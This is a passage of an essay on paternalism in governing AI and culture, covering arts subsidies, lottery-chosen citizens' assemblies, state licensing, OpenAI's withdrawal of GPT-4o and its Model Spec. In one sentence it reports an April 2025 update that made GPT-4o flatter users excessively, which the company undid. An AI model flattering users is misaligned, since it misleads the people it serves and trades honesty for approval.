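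Dworkin tried to keep officials out of these judgments by favouring general subsidies, such as tax relief on donations, over grants to chosen works. But tax relief gives the choice to donors. If a banker who pays 40% tax can deduct a $10,000 gift to an opera house, the public contributes $4,000 of it. If a cleaner who earns too little to pay income tax gives $20 to her church choir, the public contributes nothing. Giving every adult a voucher of the same value to spend on the culture of their choice would be fairer, though people might spend it all on what was already popular.

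Several philosophers, including Noël Carroll, Samuel Black and Harry Brighouse, have attacked Dworkin's argument. Liberals want the state to be impartial between ideas of the good life and also to support culture, and *Liberal neutrality or liberal tolerance?* discusses this underlying tension. Dworkin later wrote that a community could support art that would perish in the market because "art improves the value of lives available in the community". That belief is reasonable, but it is a judgment about what makes lives better, and people who disagree will still have to pay for the art. His argument avoids ranking one song above another, but it still ranks a varied culture above a uniform one.

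### Citizens' assemblies by lottery

Sahoo would give such judgments to permanent citizens' assemblies with regularly changing members, chosen by lottery and balanced by cultural community, age, region and economic position. Groups such as Indigenous peoples and linguistic minorities would have guaranteed seats in proportion to their "cultural stake" rather than their share of the vote. Independent advisers would explain the technology.

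The assemblies' decisions would bind regulators, though courts could review them. Sahoo suggests requiring a supermajority for rules that cover several communities, and letting a community opt out of rules that conflict with its values. In an emergency, an international body could recommend that countries pause deployment of some high-risk systems.

The assemblies would work in 18-month cycles, and AI companies move faster than that, so Sahoo adds pre-authorization. A company would have to show that a new kind of AI cultural product was culturally safe before releasing it, while products of an approved kind would not need a review. He offers a short proof that a new kind of product causes no cultural disempowerment during the review, because nobody is using it yet. However, the review also delays any benefits the product would bring.

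Pre-authorization also makes unfalsifiable claims more dangerous. A critic who only writes essays saying that contented users are captured can't stop anyone from using a product. Under Sahoo's rule, the company would have to prove him wrong, and it couldn't do so if he accepted no evidence, however harmless the product was. To prevent this, the assembly would need to publish in advance what would count as safe, for example that users of an AI companion in a six-month trial saw their friends as often as a comparison group did.

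Assembly members chosen by lottery, such as a bus driver, a nurse and a retired farmer, are hard to accuse of imposing the taste of a privileged class. But someone else decides which groups count as cultural communities, how large a stake each one has, who is independent enough to advise, and which products come up for review. A fall in Sahoo's index of human influence can trigger a review, and the index already counts AI authorship as a loss. If an assembly hears first from worried researchers and is then asked how strict the rules should be, it may never discuss whether there should be any rules.

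The charge therefore shifts to the people who set the agenda. This still improves on Adorno, because an agenda is public and people can dispute it. The organizers could let members add questions and call their own witnesses, including satisfied users. They could also run two assemblies with different advisers and compare the results. If one assembly banned a product and the other approved it, the advisers probably influenced the decisions more than the public did.

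Paternalism remains even if the agenda is fair. Sahoo applies his plan to AI companions, and says the assembly should ask whether they are compatible with "the community's preferred structure of human relationships". Suppose 80 of 100 members think widows should turn to their families, and one widow prefers to talk to a chatbot at night. The members may be ordinary people, but they are telling her whom to talk to. Mill had this kind of majority in mind when he wrote about the Puritans. The opt-out doesn't help her, because only communities can opt out.

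Sahoo recognises some of these dangers, warning that organised interests could capture an assembly and that asking for a community's values can fix an identity its members are still arguing about. He proposes rotating the assembly's members and regularly renewing the rules. Both are sensible, but an individual right to opt out of any rule made for one's own good would protect the widow better.

### The state as judge of culture

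Regulators would still have to enforce an assembly's decisions, and Kulveit and colleagues warn against relying on them too much. They accept that people may hope state regulation will protect them from harmful cultural changes. But if states become the main judges of acceptable expression, they gain "unprecedented power over how citizens understand and interact with the world". The same governments might by then depend less on their citizens, because AI does the work and supplies the tax revenue, so people could lose influence over the state while trying to keep their influence over culture.

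A later government could abuse a licensing system that was created for addictive AI companions. It might classify a chatbot that mocks ministers as a new kind of cultural product and delay its review until after the election. A law that only requires labels is much harder to abuse this way, since nobody needs permission to publish.

Critics can also worry too little about such power when they dislike its target. In 1933, after the new Nazi regime moved to drive jazz off German radio, Adorno wrote in "Farewell to Jazz" that the ban merely confirmed the end of music that was already finished. His opinion of jazz distracted him from the more important question of who was banning it.

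Kulveit and colleagues don't think giving citizens more power over the state is a complete answer, because a state that follows public opinion closely is more exposed to whatever is shaping that opinion. They doubt that direct democracy would necessarily satisfy people's preferences better in the long run. The worry is fair, but people could use it to justify ignoring voters whenever they think the culture has misled them. It would be safer to slow down decisions that are hard to reverse and leave the rest to ordinary politics.

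They also expect limits on AI to work mainly as stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it, and countries that give up AI's benefits may lose influence to countries that don't. If one country banned AI songs, its listeners could probably get them from abroad, while its songwriters would lose the chance to use AI tools. People have less reason to evade labels and subsidies, because these sacrifice less value.

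### When an AI company decides

Companies can override the choices of millions of people without any change in the law. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026, after announcing that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and its admirers protested again.

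Whether withdrawing GPT-4o was paternalist depends on OpenAI's reasons. Dropping a product because few people use it isn't paternalist, but OpenAI came much closer to paternalism if it withdrew the model because it thought people had grown too attached. There were grounds for concern, since in April 2025 the company had undone an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. But people can like a model's warm manner without being fooled by it.

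These users protested when they lost GPT-4o, and some were willing to pay for it, which is good evidence that they wanted it but not that it was good for them. To learn whether it was, researchers could have asked the same people six months later whether they still missed it and whether they were seeing more of their friends. The protesters had some influence, since they got the model back for half a year, but OpenAI decided when, for whom and for how long. That control is what Pettit means by domination, whether or not the company meant well. A duty to give long notice before withdrawing a companion would have helped users without requiring anybody to judge the friendship.

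OpenAI also decides how its models treat people's wishes, and it publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants the models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, minimizing harm, honesty, support for human agency, and care. Under the updated Spec, models should serve what people value and treat their instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that is.

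Instructions are only stated preferences, and people sometimes regret them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new Spec as saying that a model that optimizes for immediate approval fails its users, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment, "risking paternalism or worse". If a user asks for an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection as a decision she has already made.

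This closely resembles Berlin's objection to people who speak for someone else's real self. It also fits the evidence from Claude's users, some of whom regretted sending messages it had written for them. A warning might have helped them, while a refusal would also have frustrated the users whose messages went well. The approach does less for someone who has no regrets because she has come to believe a falsehood. In her case, the Spec's honesty requirement matters more.

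OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't train models to obey only the instructions it considers good for society, because that would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It still makes some of these judgments when it sets the boundaries for its models. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A developer could therefore design an AI companion to keep people talking, as long as it stayed within OpenAI's boundaries, and the user's instructions would rank below both OpenAI's rules and the developer's.

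Valuing human agency can itself lead to paternalism, though this is a smaller difficulty. OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. But a woman who asks a chatbot to pick her a film may not want help getting better at choosing films. Pressing that help on her would be paternalistic, even if the goal is her independence. She needs to be able to tell the chatbot to stop, and Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override the user-level principles in OpenAI's Model Spec.

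However, most people never change a default, so OpenAI has a great deal of cultural influence even if it overrides nobody's choices. The October update removed sections telling models to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI described the deletions as retiring style guidance, while Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity isn't a style. Either way, the change could affect the tone of conversations with a very large number of users, who can ask for a more curious chatbot themselves but had no vote on the default everyone else gets.
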